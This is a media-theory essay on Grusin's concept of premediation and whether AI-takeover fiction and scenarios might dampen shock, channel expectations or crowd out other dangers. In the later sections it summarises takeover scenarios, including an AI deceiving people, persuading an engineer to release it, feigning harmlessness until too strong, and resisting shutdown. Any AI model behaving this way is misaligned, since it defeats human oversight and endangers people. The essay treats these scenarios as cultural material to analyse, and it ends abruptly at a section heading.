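# Premediation theory and the anticipation of AI catastrophe

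## What premediation means and how the theory arose

In media theory, premediation means presenting possible future events in the media, whether or not they ever happen. Richard Grusin, an American scholar of new media, coined the term in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had noticed that newspapers, television channels and websites were giving less attention to what had just happened and more to what might happen next, and he interpreted this as a kind of collective self-defence. A worldwide audience had watched the attacks live and unprepared, and if the news kept showing people possible disasters, no later disaster would catch them so unprepared again.

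Grusin was writing mainly about terrorism and war, and his argument did not involve artificial intelligence. But novelists and filmmakers have told stories for decades about machines seizing control from humans, and AI researchers now write similar scenarios. If Grusin is right, these stories may already have changed how people would react to a real AI catastrophe. They could make it less of a shock, but they could also fix people's idea of what such a catastrophe looks like and draw attention away from dangers the stories leave out.

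### Remediation and the shock of 9/11

The word "premediation" plays on "remediation". In 1999 Grusin and Jay David Bolter published *Remediation*, a book about how one medium reworks another. Barreneche (2011), in *Premediation*, a review of Grusin's later book, gives the example of email, which reworks the letter; a news website that imitates a television screen would be another. Bolter and Grusin thought this reworking served two conflicting wishes. People want immediacy, where the screen feels like a window and they forget it is there. They also want hypermediacy, where more and more media appear in front of them at once, as on a cable news channel that shows a presenter, map, scrolling headlines and live pictures together. A reviewer for electronic book review noticed how hard the pair were working to get their term adopted. It was adopted, at least in universities. According to Parikka,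 in *Premediation*, another review of the later book, *Remediation* had become core reading in media studies.

In an interview with Saad Corrêa (2013), *From remediation to premediation*, Grusin places 9/11 in a longer history of news and time. Printed newspapers mostly report on what is over, and photographs strengthened that habit because a camera can only record what has already happened. Television moved the ideal into the present, especially once CNN and its rivals could send live video around the world, and by the end of the twentieth century journalists prized liveness above everything else. The attacks of September 2001 were the culmination of this shift. The publisher of Grusin's book calls them "the world's first live global media event" in a description reproduced in Monoskop's *Richard Grusin*.

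For Grusin, the September 11 attacks were also the point at which watching events live became unbearable. He uses "media shock" to mean the collective shock of seeing a catastrophe live when no earlier media version has softened it. This differs from the grief of people who lost someone in the towers and the fear of those who were near them. Because the shock comes through the screen, a viewer on another continent who knew nobody in New York could suffer it too. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of his book, Grusin (2010) places the shock both in the United States and in the global media at large.

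The theory centers on what journalists did next. Grusin told Saad Corrêa that, to avoid living through such a moment again, they took on the new task of showing potential catastrophes ahead of time. He listed the next terrorist attack, climate change, pandemics, financial crises and the collapse of infrastructure. The list dates from 2013 and does not include AI. He added that journalists continued to report on the past and the present, but gave the future a larger share of their coverage.

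### From the 2003 lectures to the 2010 book

Grusin had moved to Detroit two months before the attacks to chair the English department at Wayne State University. University of Maryland's *Richard A. Grusin, Premediation*, part of a website on the literature of 9/11, traces how the idea developed from there. Grusin first looked for remediation in the media after the attacks, but found that the concept was not enough. He presented premediation to audiences in Utrecht and Amsterdam in March 2003, just before the United States invaded Iraq, and lectured on it in Milan that October. His article "Premediation" appeared in the journal *Criticism* in 2004, and an Italian translation appeared in a film magazine around the same time. In August 2008 he started a blog where he tried to think the concept through "on the fly", as its subtitle put it. His book, *Premediation: Affect and Mediality After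 9/11*, was published in 2010.

Grusin changed his mind about how premediation began. In the 2004 article, as Mohr (2010) points out in *Premediating the Future in an Era of Securitization*, he insisted that it was a fundamentally American response to 9/11. By the time of the book, he held that it had begun before the attacks and that they intensified it. The later version is easier to believe, since disaster films had been wrecking American cities on screen for years. But if people were already premediating catastrophes before September 2001, the shock of that day cannot have given rise to the practice. It also follows, more awkwardly for the theory, that premediation had not been enough to prevent the shock. Grusin can reply that there was too little of it or that it was the wrong kind, but the second reply depends heavily on what he counts as the right kind.

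The book also applies the idea beyond terrorism. Its conclusion discusses two hurricanes that struck the Gulf Coast in September 2008 (Gustav and Ike), the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and the protests in Iran that journalists named the "Twitter revolution". Grusin explained to Saad Corrêa that the word has three senses in the book: the imagining of future media technologies, the presentation of future events, and the way social networks extend into the near future, as when a person posts a photograph and waits for somebody to comment on it. He thought this everyday waiting was the most powerful of the three. The second sense is the one that matters for catastrophes, so this report covers the rest of the theory only where it bears on the presentation of future events.

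### Four features of the concept

Grusin's use of "premediation" is much stricter than "a story about the future". It requires a range of scenarios, good and bad, wide enough that whatever happens will resemble one of them, so a single prophecy does not qualify, however vivid. He thinks these scenarios rest on a vaguer, general sense of what might happen. Parikka quotes a passage in which Grusin says that even the most specific scenario draws on "potentialities" from which later events might or might not emerge. Parikka liked this idea but thought it needed more discussion, since a radically open future is easily mistaken for a long list of possible ones.

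Grusin was most explicit about the form of premediation in October 2008, during the American presidential campaign. He wrote that premediation shows the future in a format meant to be indistinguishable from the one the media use to show the present or the recent past. A weather map that forecasts a hurricane does not qualify, because reporters use different conventions to cover a hurricane as it strikes or afterwards. An ordinary opinion poll does not qualify either, because a table of percentages does not look like election-night coverage. But on CNN, the presenter John King was running through possible results of the coming election on an interactive map, drawing on it and zooming in as he went. He had used the same technology to report the primaries, so viewers in October saw something very like what they would see in November. Grusin called this premediation "in a strict sense".

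The form matters because Grusin is less interested in what people believe about the future than in how it feels to them. The technical term is affect, which means bodily and collective feeling, such as unease or anticipation. *Richard Grusin on affect, premediation and security* (Parikka, 2010), notes on a talk Grusin gave in Cambridge, describes affect as a way of understanding what media do to people apart from anything the media signify. Grusin gave an example from his own life. Whenever he felt low about Barack Obama's chances in 2008, he would visit FiveThirtyEight, a website that turned polls into electoral projections, and come away calmer. He had already seen most of the figures elsewhere, and he concluded that he was reassured by the map of the United States, which was mostly blue and looked just as he expected it to look when Obama won.

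Most of the futures in the news are less pleasant than that one, and people mainly remember the theory for Grusin's claim about them. In a line that Parikka quotes, he writes that premediation serves to "maintain a low level of fear in the present" and so prevent another media shock on the scale of 9/11. Mohr calls it a paradox that the media should reduce collective anxiety by invoking the worst. This is less of a paradox if premediation raises everyday anxiety but reduces anxiety on the day of a disaster. Even so, Grusin is not consistent about whether people end up more or less frightened overall. Barreneche quotes him as saying that premediation fosters and fulfils an "anticipation of security" while continuing to promote collective insecurity, which leaves the net effect unclear.

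Grusin sees more than the nerves of television viewers at stake in this. He connects premediation with securitisation, by which he means the reorganisation of public life around anticipating threats and heading them off. He took the idea from the later lectures of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Governments that work in this way want people to keep posting, buying and travelling, as Barreneche explains, because all of it leaves records that officials can search for signs of what is coming. News organisations become part of the same machinery when they supply the public with threats to anticipate. (Scholars of security policy soon took up the term for purposes of their own.)

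The remaining feature of premediation is that it has effects even if the anticipated event never happens. A family that boards up its windows for a storm, for example, spends the evening working and sleeps badly even if the storm misses them. In *Remediating 9/11*, a chapter of the book, Grusin (2010) contrasts two ways of thinking about the future. In one, the future is settled or becoming settled, and the only question is what it will be. In the other, half-formed futures already affect the present, "whether or not they ever come about". He borrows the contrast from the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who distinguished between a dead past and a past that still affects the living.

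### Why premediation is not prediction

A forecaster who names the wrong winner has failed. Someone who premediates ten outcomes, nine of which never happen, has not, because he was never trying to pick one. Grusin returns to this point so often that University of Maryland's *The Video Game Metaphor, Premediation* finds his tone "abrasive", and suspects that he had been misunderstood before. Some of the trouble may lie in the word, which people misread as "premeditation". (The copy of the publisher's blurb on Monoskop actually has "premeditated" where the sense calls for "premediated".)

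His main comparison is with video games. In a passage that the University of Maryland quotes at length, he writes that premediating is more like designing a game than predicting the future. A designer has to build every path a player might take, including those that most players will never find, but doesn't need to know which path any given player will choose. Some moves are still impossible from where the player stands, and the game's rules and rewards encourage only some of the countless others.

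The Maryland critique objects that games have winners, so the comparison brings back the idea of a preferred ending that somebody is working towards, which Grusin wanted to keep out. It proposes an online role-playing game instead, which nobody wins. This would tidy up the metaphor but lose its most useful part, which is that Grusin's designer strongly influences the ending without dictating it, through what she builds and rewards. In the same way, many different scenarios can push people in one direction because they share whatever their makers never thought to vary.

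In the same part of the book, Grusin makes a second comparison, with weather forecasting. A forecast is meant to be right about tomorrow, whereas premediating the weather would mean imagining every kind of weather that could conceivably arise, so that none of it came as a surprise. Together with the 2008 remarks, this gives two tests for premediation, one for the number of futures and one for the form in which they appear, and an ordinary forecast fails both.

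Grusin did not always keep to his strict definition of premediation, and sometimes used the word for any heavy coverage of something that had not happened yet. As Hurricane Sandy approached the American coast in October 2012, his blog post *Premediating Sandy* (2012) described the storm as already premediated by print, television and social media, which had been calling it a "Frankenstorm" for days. He may have meant the news coverage around the forecast rather than the forecast itself, since reporters cover the wait for a storm much as they cover the storm. But a single approaching hurricane is hardly the multiplicity of futures that the strict definition requires.

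Showing a future is also different from trying to bring it about, and people may do it to prevent that future. Early in 2008 Grusin posted a video named after 20 January 2009, the day George W. Bush was due to leave office. It concerned the fear he and some others had that Bush would use emergency powers to stay. Stevenson (2008), in *Paranoia and Premediation*, reported that Grusin wondered whether exposing the scenario might keep it from happening. Bush left on time, but this does not show whether the video had any effect. The experiment does show that Grusin thought premediation could work in both directions, making a war seem certain through repeated showing or putting people on guard against a seizure of power.

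### The Iraq war

Grusin built the theory on the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. For more than a year before the invasion, newspapers, television and news websites presented the public with one military or political scenario after another. In a passage quoted by Barreneche, Grusin writes that the number of scenarios mattered more than their accuracy, because there were so many that the war "came to seem" inevitable (the review's text contains an error here). The scenarios disagreed about nearly everything, but they all included the war. A viewer who was weighing a short war against a long one, or wondering what would follow the fall of Baghdad, may therefore have stopped asking whether there should be a war at all.

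Premediation can make an event seem already under way, as well as inevitable. In a 2010 interview that University of Maryland quotes, Grusin said that the coverage prepared the public to meet the invasion "as if it had already been happening", and that this would dampen any resistance. In *Premediation and Social Justice (1)*, a post to an academic mailing list, Grusin (2014) says that the result was much less uproar when the invasion came than in February 2003, a month earlier, when protesters had marched all over the world.

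To his credit, Grusin first made the argument in the Netherlands before the war began, so he was not merely explaining the quiet after the fact. His evidence for the crucial link between the coverage and the feeling is the response of his audiences. In the same 2014 post, he says that most of those who had protested admitted they had felt the futility of it even while marching. But these were academics and students at a lecture on why they should have felt that way, and nobody asked the people who had stayed at home. The huge February marches are also a difficulty for the theory, because they came after a year of the coverage that was supposed to wear resistance down.

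The drop between February and March has more ordinary explanations. A march to stop a war has no purpose once the war has started. A war can also seem inevitable because a government has plainly decided to fight it, and in that case, viewers who saw troops on the border drew a sensible conclusion. The most I would say for Grusin is that the coverage may well have helped turn an expectation into a settled mood, and that his account of that mood seemed accurate to people who had shared it.

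Grusin's work claims both that premediation reduces the shock of an event, as one would expect from a theory that starts with 9/11, and that it makes one future seem inevitable. The Iraq case, his best-known example, supports only the second claim. Americans were not going to suffer media shock from an invasion that their own government had announced. The scenarios are supposed to have reduced opposition instead.

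### Ferguson and the event that need not happen

In August 2014, police officer Darren Wilson shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri. Protests followed, some of them violent. A grand jury was to decide that November whether to charge Wilson. For some time beforehand, the state's governor, the police and the news media prepared the public for a decision not to charge him and for violence in response. Grusin (2014) discusses the coverage in *Premediation and Social Justice (2)*, another post to the same list.

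Television reporters illustrated their talk of the violence they feared with footage of violence from the summer, so a riot that might happen looked like one already under way. This is a literal example of Grusin's requirement about form. He argues that viewers felt much as they would have felt watching a report of actual violence. Meanwhile, schools cancelled classes and shopkeepers boarded up their windows, as people do before a blizzard or a hurricane, and reporters used the language of storms. He thinks this was harmful because it made violence by Black protesters look like a force of nature.

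The jury did not indict Wilson, but Grusin's claim does not depend on that outcome. If it had indicted him and the streets had stayed quiet, the public would still have spent those weeks watching the media anticipate riots by Black people, and the coverage would still have produced and reinforced racist attitudes towards them. A forecaster could have admitted afterwards that he had been wrong, but the mood created by the coverage would have remained. In *Premediation and Social Justice (4)*, Grusin (2014) puts much of the blame on the police, who, he says, made sure that the expectation of violence confirmed what racist viewers already believed.

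This is Grusin's clearest illustration of an effect that does not depend on the outcome, but it is only an illustration. November 2014 was not quiet, so no one could compare what happened with a quiet outcome, and he cites no measurement of what viewers thought before and after the coverage. Researchers could make such a measurement without waiting for the event, because if showing people a future changes them whether or not it arrives, the change should already be detectable.

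Grusin found a more cheerful case in Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement of 2011. For several months, the magazine *Adbusters* announced on social media that people would occupy Wall Street on 17 September. They never technically did, but Grusin argues in the post on Ferguson that the announced occupation gave supporters the shared feeling of having carried one out and worried the New York police and the political establishment.

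## What the theory implies about AI and where its critics disagree

Grusin's examples are mostly wars, storms, elections and protests, so anyone who applies his theory to AI has to work out what it implies. It supports several predictions, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Three claims about AI

The dampening claim comes from Grusin, who says the purpose of premediation is to prevent another media shock. Applied to AI, it means that people who have spent their lives watching stories about machines turning on their makers would be less shocked by a real AI catastrophe than they would have been without those stories. The claim does not extend to someone whose hospital loses power because an AI system has attacked the grid.

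The best evidence for this claim would be a disaster after which people who had seen many stories of that kind were less distressed than similar people who had seen few. If both groups were equally distressed, or the experienced viewers were more distressed, that would count against it. Similar people would be hard to find, because viewers choose their own films, and those who enjoy disaster films may already have been difficult to upset. Researchers would also have to ask about surprise and distress separately, because someone who always expected the disaster might still be too distressed to sleep for a month.

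In Grusin's account, premediation also has the drawback of sustaining a low level of fear before any catastrophe occurs. Researchers could look for that fear now. If people who follow AI scenarios closely were no more uneasy than anyone else, half of the mechanism he describes would be missing.

The channelling claim follows from what Grusin says about Iraq, where the scenarios differed about nearly everything except that there would be a war. Stories about AI also differ, over whether the machines hate us or are merely indifferent, or whether people win in the end, but nearly all share the premise that somebody builds the machines. If Grusin is right about Iraq, a public that is busy comparing the endings may stop asking whether anyone should build the machines. A survey experiment would support the claim if people who had read such scenarios thought a takeover was harder to avoid than people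 who had read something else did, and would count against it if the two groups gave the same answers.

Even a positive result would not confirm Grusin's explanation in particular. People tend to believe what they have heard often, because familiar statements feel true. Astrid Erll (2022) discusses this as the "validity effect" in *The hidden power of implicit collective memory*. Grusin's explanation depends on variety, so ten scenarios that share only a premise should make that premise seem more certain than one scenario read ten times. If the single scenario had the same effect, repetition would explain the result without the theory of premediation.

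Grusin does not make the crowding-out claim and might well reject it, since a public that had seen as many futures as he asks for would have no neglected dangers left. The only support for it in his work is his remark that a video game rewards only some of the moves open to a player. The makers of AI stories are also rewarded for only some of their choices. A screenwriter needs a villain and a climax, so a danger with neither, such as a slow decline in people's ability to manage without the machines, makes a poor film however likely it is.

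Supporting this claim requires evidence that the stories reduce attention to the dangers they leave out. Finding a danger that the stories omit and the public ignores isn't enough, because the public might have ignored it anyway. People who have just read about a takeover should care less about, for example, unfair automated loan decisions than people who have not, or newspapers should cover those decisions less as they cover takeover more. If concern about takeover and concern about loan decisions rise together, the claim is wrong, at least for that pair.

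Crowding out would also limit dampening. If the familiar stories cover only a narrow range of dangers, they can at best prepare people for a catastrophe like those in the films, and any other kind of AI disaster would still come as a full shock.

### Acting on imagined plots

Marieke de Goede's *Beyond risk* (2008) extends the idea of premediation from the news media to officials who can act on the threats they imagine. In the ordinary language of risk, officials estimate the likelihood and size of a loss, usually from records of earlier losses, as insurers do. De Goede argues that premediation uses this language but also goes beyond it. An official who imagines a plot that nobody has attempted has no record to consult, but can still cite the plot as a reason to search luggage or freeze a bank account today. She thinks this deliberate use of imagination feeds desire as well as anxiety, so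 fear is not the only thing that sustains it.

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that American security services had not used enough imagination to foresee them. In *Performing preemption*, de Goede, Simon and Hoijtink (2014) introduce studies of what happened when agencies tried to make imagination part of office routine. Preparing for the worst sounded impressive in speeches but met repeated obstacles in practice. De Goede and colleagues argue that these obstacles slowed pre-emption and also helped determine what it became in each field.

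Grusin noticed the same development at the FBI. In October 2009 he wrote about a new guide that let its agents look into threats that had not materialised and perhaps never would. Two months later, on Christmas Day, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253. The *New York Times* reported that the intelligence agencies had failed to "connect the dots". Grusin replied on his blog that the agencies had been searching their data for plots that already existed, and so had treated the future as a matter of probability. He thought they should have used the data to generate as many potential plots as they could. He also thought they had misread a warning from the suspect's father, who had gone to the American embassy in Nigeria because his son's radicalisation worried him. The father had no details of a plot, so his visit did not trigger an alert. Grusin argued that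 officials might have kept the son off the plane if they had paid attention to the father's worry itself.

This example gives Grusin's argument little support. The father's warning concerned one real man, and officials could have acted on it without imagining anything. A longer list of potential plots would not have helped them decide which passenger to stop. They needed some idea of which plots were likely, which meant relying on the probabilities that Grusin wanted to play down. A reader of the blog doubted that any large bureaucracy could imagine a future, and feared what one might do if it acted without any basis in the past. Grusin replied that he also had reservations about premediation as a security strategy.

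Officials have even less evidence about AI takeover than they had about terrorism. Terrorists have attacked many times, so analysts can count the attacks. No machine has ever taken over a country, so a government that wants to prevent a takeover has to rely heavily on arguments and scenarios. The lack of a record is no reason to ignore the danger, because every new danger lacks one at the start. But it makes the choice of scenarios more important, since officials may spend money and write laws based on them. If channelling and crowding out happen at all, researchers should look for them in the disasters that governments choose to rehearse, as well as in opinion polls.

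### How old stories shape new events

Erll, who studies how societies remember, uses "premediation" in a different sense from Grusin. In what she calls "mnemonic premediation", people repeat a way of telling a story so often that it is no longer tied to the event it first described, and they then apply it to new events. The storytellers need not have been thinking about the future, whereas Grusin's theory, as Erll notes, is about the explicit representation of future disasters.

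Erll's main case begins in 1857, when Indian soldiers, farmers and princes rose against British rule in northern India. The British called the rising a mutiny, which implied that it was unlawful and that only soldiers had taken part. *The Times* of London printed real and invented eyewitness accounts that dwelt on atrocities against British women and children. Karl Marx exposed one of the witnesses as a liar that same year. Later histories and novels told the story the same way, sometimes word for word, and plays, films and television followed them. In 1919, at Amritsar, Colonel Dyer of the British Indian Army ordered his soldiers to fire on a largely peaceful crowd trapped in a walled enclosure, and they killed hundreds. The historian Edward John Thompson suggested in 1925 that inherited ideas about the Mutiny lay behind the massacre, and Erll thinks this quite possible. As late as 2005,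 the *Daily Mail* called a Bollywood film about the rebellion "fanatically anti-British", echoing the word "fanatical" that British writers had used for resistance to colonial rule for a century and a half.

Most discussion of science fiction and AI relies on the broad sense of premediation. A film about one war between people and machines doesn't meet Grusin's strict sense, because it offers no range of futures and rarely looks like a newscast. It can still give viewers a way to understand a later report about a chatbot that deceived its testers, for example. They may not realise that they are relying on a film. Erll draws on research into source amnesia, in which people remember an idea but forget where they got it and whether it was fact or fiction. Someone may feel sure that an intelligent machine would fight anyone who tried to switch it off, but not remember that they got the idea from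 a film.

Erll's account fits the channelling claim well. Amritsar also suggests how crowding out might work, since an officer who already believes he is facing a mutiny will not look closely at who is in the crowd. But the case does not support the dampening claim. If Thompson was right, two generations of stories had left the British more likely to panic. So anyone who argues that AI films will soften the shock of a catastrophe needs to draw on more than Erll's sense of premediation.

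The evidence for Erll's account is weaker than the history makes it seem. Thompson was guessing at another man's state of mind. Erll acknowledges that her subject spans generations, whereas most experiments on priming, in which something a person has seen affects a later response without their noticing, find effects that last minutes or hours. Studies of how news coverage frames an issue have found effects lasting between ten days and three weeks. Psychologists have also failed to reproduce many of the more striking priming results. Erll thinks societies prolong the effects by retelling the same stories in every medium they have. This is plausible for AI, given how many such stories there are, but the experiments she cites are much too short to show it.

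### Could any event refute the theory?

Grusin's strongest claim about premediation, in a passage that Barreneche quotes, is that nothing can happen "outside its premediation". This goes well beyond dampening and channelling. He reasons that the future will be full of media that rework the ones we have now, and that in this sense the future is remediated before it arrives. Barreneche found the idea compelling but underdeveloped, and complained that Grusin lists his examples without analysing them.

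On a modest reading, Grusin means that people will experience every event through kinds of media they already know. This is probably true of an AI catastrophe, which most people would learn about from phone alerts, shaky video and news broadcasts. But it was also true of September 11, which still shocked the people who watched it on television. The modest reading therefore gives no reason to expect that an AI catastrophe would be less shocking.

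On a bolder reading, he means that somebody will have presented every event in advance. One event that nobody had imagined would refute this, but critics would struggle to find one, because there are so many stories that a determined searcher can nearly always find something similar. If an AI system emptied the world's bank accounts, he would find a thriller about bank computers, and if it talked everyone out of having children, he would probably find a short story. The bold reading therefore fits an event that astonished everybody just as well as one that everybody expected. To make it testable, someone would have to specify beforehand which stories count, how many people must have seen them and how close the resemblance has to be.

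Grusin sometimes sounds less sweeping. One page earlier in the book, as University of Maryland notes, he writes that premediation "does not do away with the real". He also told Saad Corrêa that the dominant way of using media in any period is never total, because others always compete with it. That allows for an event that nobody has premediated. His later work on "radical mediation", which he explained in Pires's *Interview with Richard Grusin* (2015), seems to rule out such an event again, because it treats everything as a form of mediation, including living bodies and life itself. Grusin denied that he was forcing everything into one total explanation, and said that he was insisting on the differences between things. Still, if everything is mediation, an unmediated event is impossible by definition, and nothing that happens with AI could count for or against the view. The dampening, channelling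 and crowding-out claims are more useful because they could turn out to be false.

### Hansen's objection about autonomy

The media theorist Mark Hansen raised a different worry, which Grusin answers in the book. If premediation shapes everything people know, and even how they think, how can anyone preserve individual autonomy, which is based in tradition and cultural memory? Mohr reports that Grusin considers the question beside the point. Grusin argues that human minds and technology have evolved together, so we cannot conceive of a mind that reasons outside the habits it has acquired from media. He thinks people who want political change should work out how to use affect for their own purposes. Parikka took a similar point from Grusin's Cambridge talk, that resistance has to work within the patterns of everyday life because people cannot do without habits.

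Grusin replies to the claim that a mind can be free of all media, but Hansen needs only the weaker claim that a person can examine a particular scenario and reject it. People can do this even though they depend on media, just as they can disagree with a sentence in the language they use to argue.

It therefore matters how far people can correct for what they have absorbed from AI stories. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants in an experiment how such stories affect expectations, then asking all of them what they expect. If the warning removed most of the effect, Hansen would have the stronger argument, and channelling would be fairly easy to counteract. Mohr, who has a similar doubt, thinks Grusin's account of media and feeling needs support from recent work on how thinking and feeling occur together. If they do occur together, a good argument about AI might calm or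 alarm people as effectively as a map of mostly blue states calmed Grusin.

### Warnings meant to rouse people

Grusin's advice to use affect for political purposes is hard to reconcile with the view of premediation as a sedative, and he often praised campaigners who used premediation to spur people to act. In October 2008 the progressive group MoveOn emailed its supporters a link to a video set after an Obama defeat. The web page around the video imitated a political blog, with half-joking stories about the consequences and a Dow Jones index below 8,000. MoveOn hoped to frighten its supporters into voting. Grusin thought this brilliant but risky, because it insulted the people whose votes it sought, and he conceded that probably nobody would ever know whether it had worked. Obama's opponents tried something similar that month. A local Republican chairman in Pennsylvania asked a rally to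 imagine waking up on 5 November with Obama as president, knowing that they could have volunteered to prevent it.

Grusin also admired *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's global warming campaign, which consisted of a slideshow, a documentary film, a book, a website and teaching material. He wrote that Gore had premediated many different but related ecological catastrophes, and he considered this a progressive use of the technique. Climate change is closer to AI than an election is, because neither climate change nor AI has a polling day on which people can settle the matter. Grusin's own video about Bush's last day in office had an even more ambitious aim. Stevenson framed that aim by asking whether, if premediation had made the Iraq war look like a foregone conclusion, people could use the same tactic to fight back.

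In his 2014 posts on social justice, Grusin still hoped that premediation could help protest movements. He argued that Occupy Wall Street had failed to grow because it had not premediated a larger future. He suggested that protesters announce mass marches well in advance, to make political leaders anxious enough to reform the policing and imprisonment of Black men, but said he lacked the expertise to judge whether this could work. In *Premediation and Social Justice (3)*, Grusin (2014) also observed that Facebook and Twitter both intensify and defuse protest.

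By Grusin's account, premediation paralysed the public before the Iraq war but might send it to the polls in 2008. The theory alone does not settle whether a warning about AI will paralyse people or move them to act. His examples suggest an answer, though he does not draw it himself. Every Iraq scenario included the war, whereas MoveOn's supporters saw a defeat they could still prevent by voting. People may resign themselves to an outcome that appears in every scenario but fight over one that seems to depend on what they do. If so, stories in which somebody always builds the machines and the machines always rebel would leave people resigned, and a warning that also showed how people had prevented the catastrophe would be more likely to rouse them. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same story of an AI catastrophe and showing only one group how it could be prevented.

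## Whether AI-takeover stories and scenarios fit the definition

AI-takeover stories easily fit the broad sense of premediation, which covers any earlier story that shapes how people understand a later event. It is less clear whether they fit Grusin's own stricter sense. No study seems to apply his theory to AI takeover at length, and Grusin does not appear to have written about AI since 2023. Scholars of AI stories mostly do not use his terms, but they have described the stories in enough detail to compare them with his definition.

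Several of these scholars make something like the channelling claim. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, argue that people's ideas about AI can influence how it is built, used and regulated even when those ideas have little to do with the technology. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, sets fiction aside and examines public debate since the release of ChatGPT. He thinks the common narratives affect which questions people ask about AI and what they consider possible. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames science fiction more directly. Generations of engineers grew up on it, and some colleges now use it to teach computer science. Grba argues that it makes certain concepts attractive whether or not they are valid, and that better ideas lose out. (He also finds much of the prose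 turgid and kitschy, which has no bearing on how influential it is.)

These are arguments about what people think, whereas Grusin cares more about how the future feels and what it looks like on a screen. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) comes closest to his approach. Goode asks why AI stories grip people, and in particular why people find AI creepy. He accepts that much popular coverage is sensational, but doubts that correcting it will achieve much on its own. AI is hard to understand and its future is harder still, so he thinks people need "evocative stories" before they will engage with the subject at all. Grba is less hopeful, and thinks science fiction can supply metaphors for a thought experiment but no valid foresight, because its writers aim to entertain. On Grusin's theory both could be right, since a scenario does not have to be accurate to affect people.

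### Three tests and four kinds of text

The first two columns of the table below cover number and form, the two tests of premediation in Grusin's strict sense. The third covers circulation, because premediation can maintain a low level of fear only if people keep encountering it. Films can qualify as premediation in principle, although most of Grusin's examples come from the news. *Beyond risk* describes his concept as covering the "cultural industries" as well as news media.

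| Kind of text | Many futures? | Looks like coverage of the real event? | Circulates continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature film (*The Terminator*, 1984) | No | No | Yes, as a reference in journalism |
| Mock news film of an AI attack | No | Yes | Only while people share it |
| Written takeover scenario | Partly | No | Partly |
| News report of expert forecasts | Partly | No | Yes |

*The Terminator* shows only one future, although a soldier who has come back from it tells the heroine that it is one possible future from her point of view. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) summarizes that future as one in which an AI system called Skynet becomes aware of itself, perceives humans as a threat and goes to war with them. The audience sees the war only in short scenes, none of which resembles a news report. Most of the action takes place in Los Angeles in 1984, where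 a single machine is hunting the heroine, a waitress. The film does include a television bulletin, but it covers the murder of a woman with the same name as the heroine, and anyone watching it would assume that the killer was human.

The film does much better on circulation. Goode noted more than thirty years after its 1984 release that journalists still referred to it frequently. Some used "Skynet" as shorthand for the dangers of advanced AI, and others used it to mock people they thought had fallen for science fiction. But these references mostly repeat a name and a premise, and a reader who sees "Skynet" in a headline doesn't relive the film.

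A mock news film passes the test of form almost by definition, and fiction can hardly come closer to what Grusin had in mind. A film-maker who wanted to do for AI what MoveOn did with its imitation blog could use a studio presenter, shaky phone footage and a caption announcing power cuts in three cities, and somebody who missed the beginning might take it for a real broadcast. But the film would show one attack on one day, and a few minutes of video cannot keep people uneasy for years unless they keep sharing it. They might do so. Grusin observed in 2014 that print and television had absorbed social media so thoroughly that treating them separately would be a mistake. Thirty mock bulletins, each about a different AI disaster and shared for a year, would fit his definition better than anything in the cinema.

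Written scenarios offer more variety than the film. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, sums up the usual version. People build a system more intelligent than any human, it outsmarts them by deception, force or persuasion, and it gains enormous power and destroys everybody. Much of this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known example is a system that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources, including the people. Such a system might break into computers, talk an engineer into releasing it, or pretend to be harmless until it was too strong to stop. The methods vary, but on Thelot's account the outcome is always the same, which is why the table gives this kind of text only "partly" for number.

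Bostrom's paperclip story does not fit the definition in form. It is a thought experiment, and no reporter would cover a real disaster by describing an abstract machine that pursues a goal too literally. A scenario written as a dated chronicle would come closer, because a journalist could turn its entries into headlines, but readers would still know from the layout that it was a forecast.

Grba traces the idea behind these scenarios to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered runaway machine intelligence in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Two decades later Jack Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, described machines that would improve themselves until they reached "ultraintelligence". By the late 1980s Raymond Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had developed this into the singularity, a point after which technological change would become irreversible. Vinge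 was both a computer scientist and a science fiction novelist, so scenarios and stories were never clearly separate. For most of this time the readers were specialists and enthusiasts. The wider public encountered the idea through events such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us.

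Baker quotes two ordinary news reports of what AI experts expect. In one, researchers asked 2,778 experts about the future, and five percent said the technology would lead to collapse. In the other, more than half of AI experts believe there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction. Both could be true despite seeming contradictory, because someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance does not expect it to happen. Each figure implies at least two futures, one with a catastrophe and one without, but describes neither. Like ordinary opinion polls, and for the same reason, the figures do not meet the definition's requirement of form, and there is no AI equivalent of Grusin's mostly blue map.

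The test of form is awkward to apply here because nobody has ever reported an AI takeover. If AI systems attacked a power grid, the coverage would look like coverage of a blackout, which viewers have already seen. If they gradually took over the running of companies and ministries, the coverage would look like business news, much of it positive for a long time. If they took over fast enough to silence the broadcasters, there would be no coverage for anybody to have imitated, and strict premediation would have been impossible.

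Goode notices the reverse resemblance, in which reports about real AI systems increasingly remind people of unsettling images from fiction. This connection fits the broad sense of premediation well, but a report that reminds viewers of a film shares only the film's mood. Television reporters in Ferguson had real footage of earlier violence to show, whereas an editor who prints a still from *The Terminator* next to an article about a new AI model has no comparable footage, and readers can see that the skull-faced robot is a prop.

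None of the four passes all three tests, but Grusin did not mean the concept for single works. He applied it to a year of coverage before a war, and no broadcast from that year would have passed alone either. Taken together, AI stories and forecasts are numerous and have circulated for decades, but they still fail, mainly on form.

This weakness affects the theory's claim about dampening more than its claim about channelling. Dampening requires viewers to have seen something that looked like the real broadcast, which AI films do not give them. Channelling can work with scenarios of any form, as long as there are many and they share a premise. Grusin's theory therefore gives better reason to expect AI stories to make a takeover seem inevitable than to expect them to cushion the shock of one.

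### How much the stories differ

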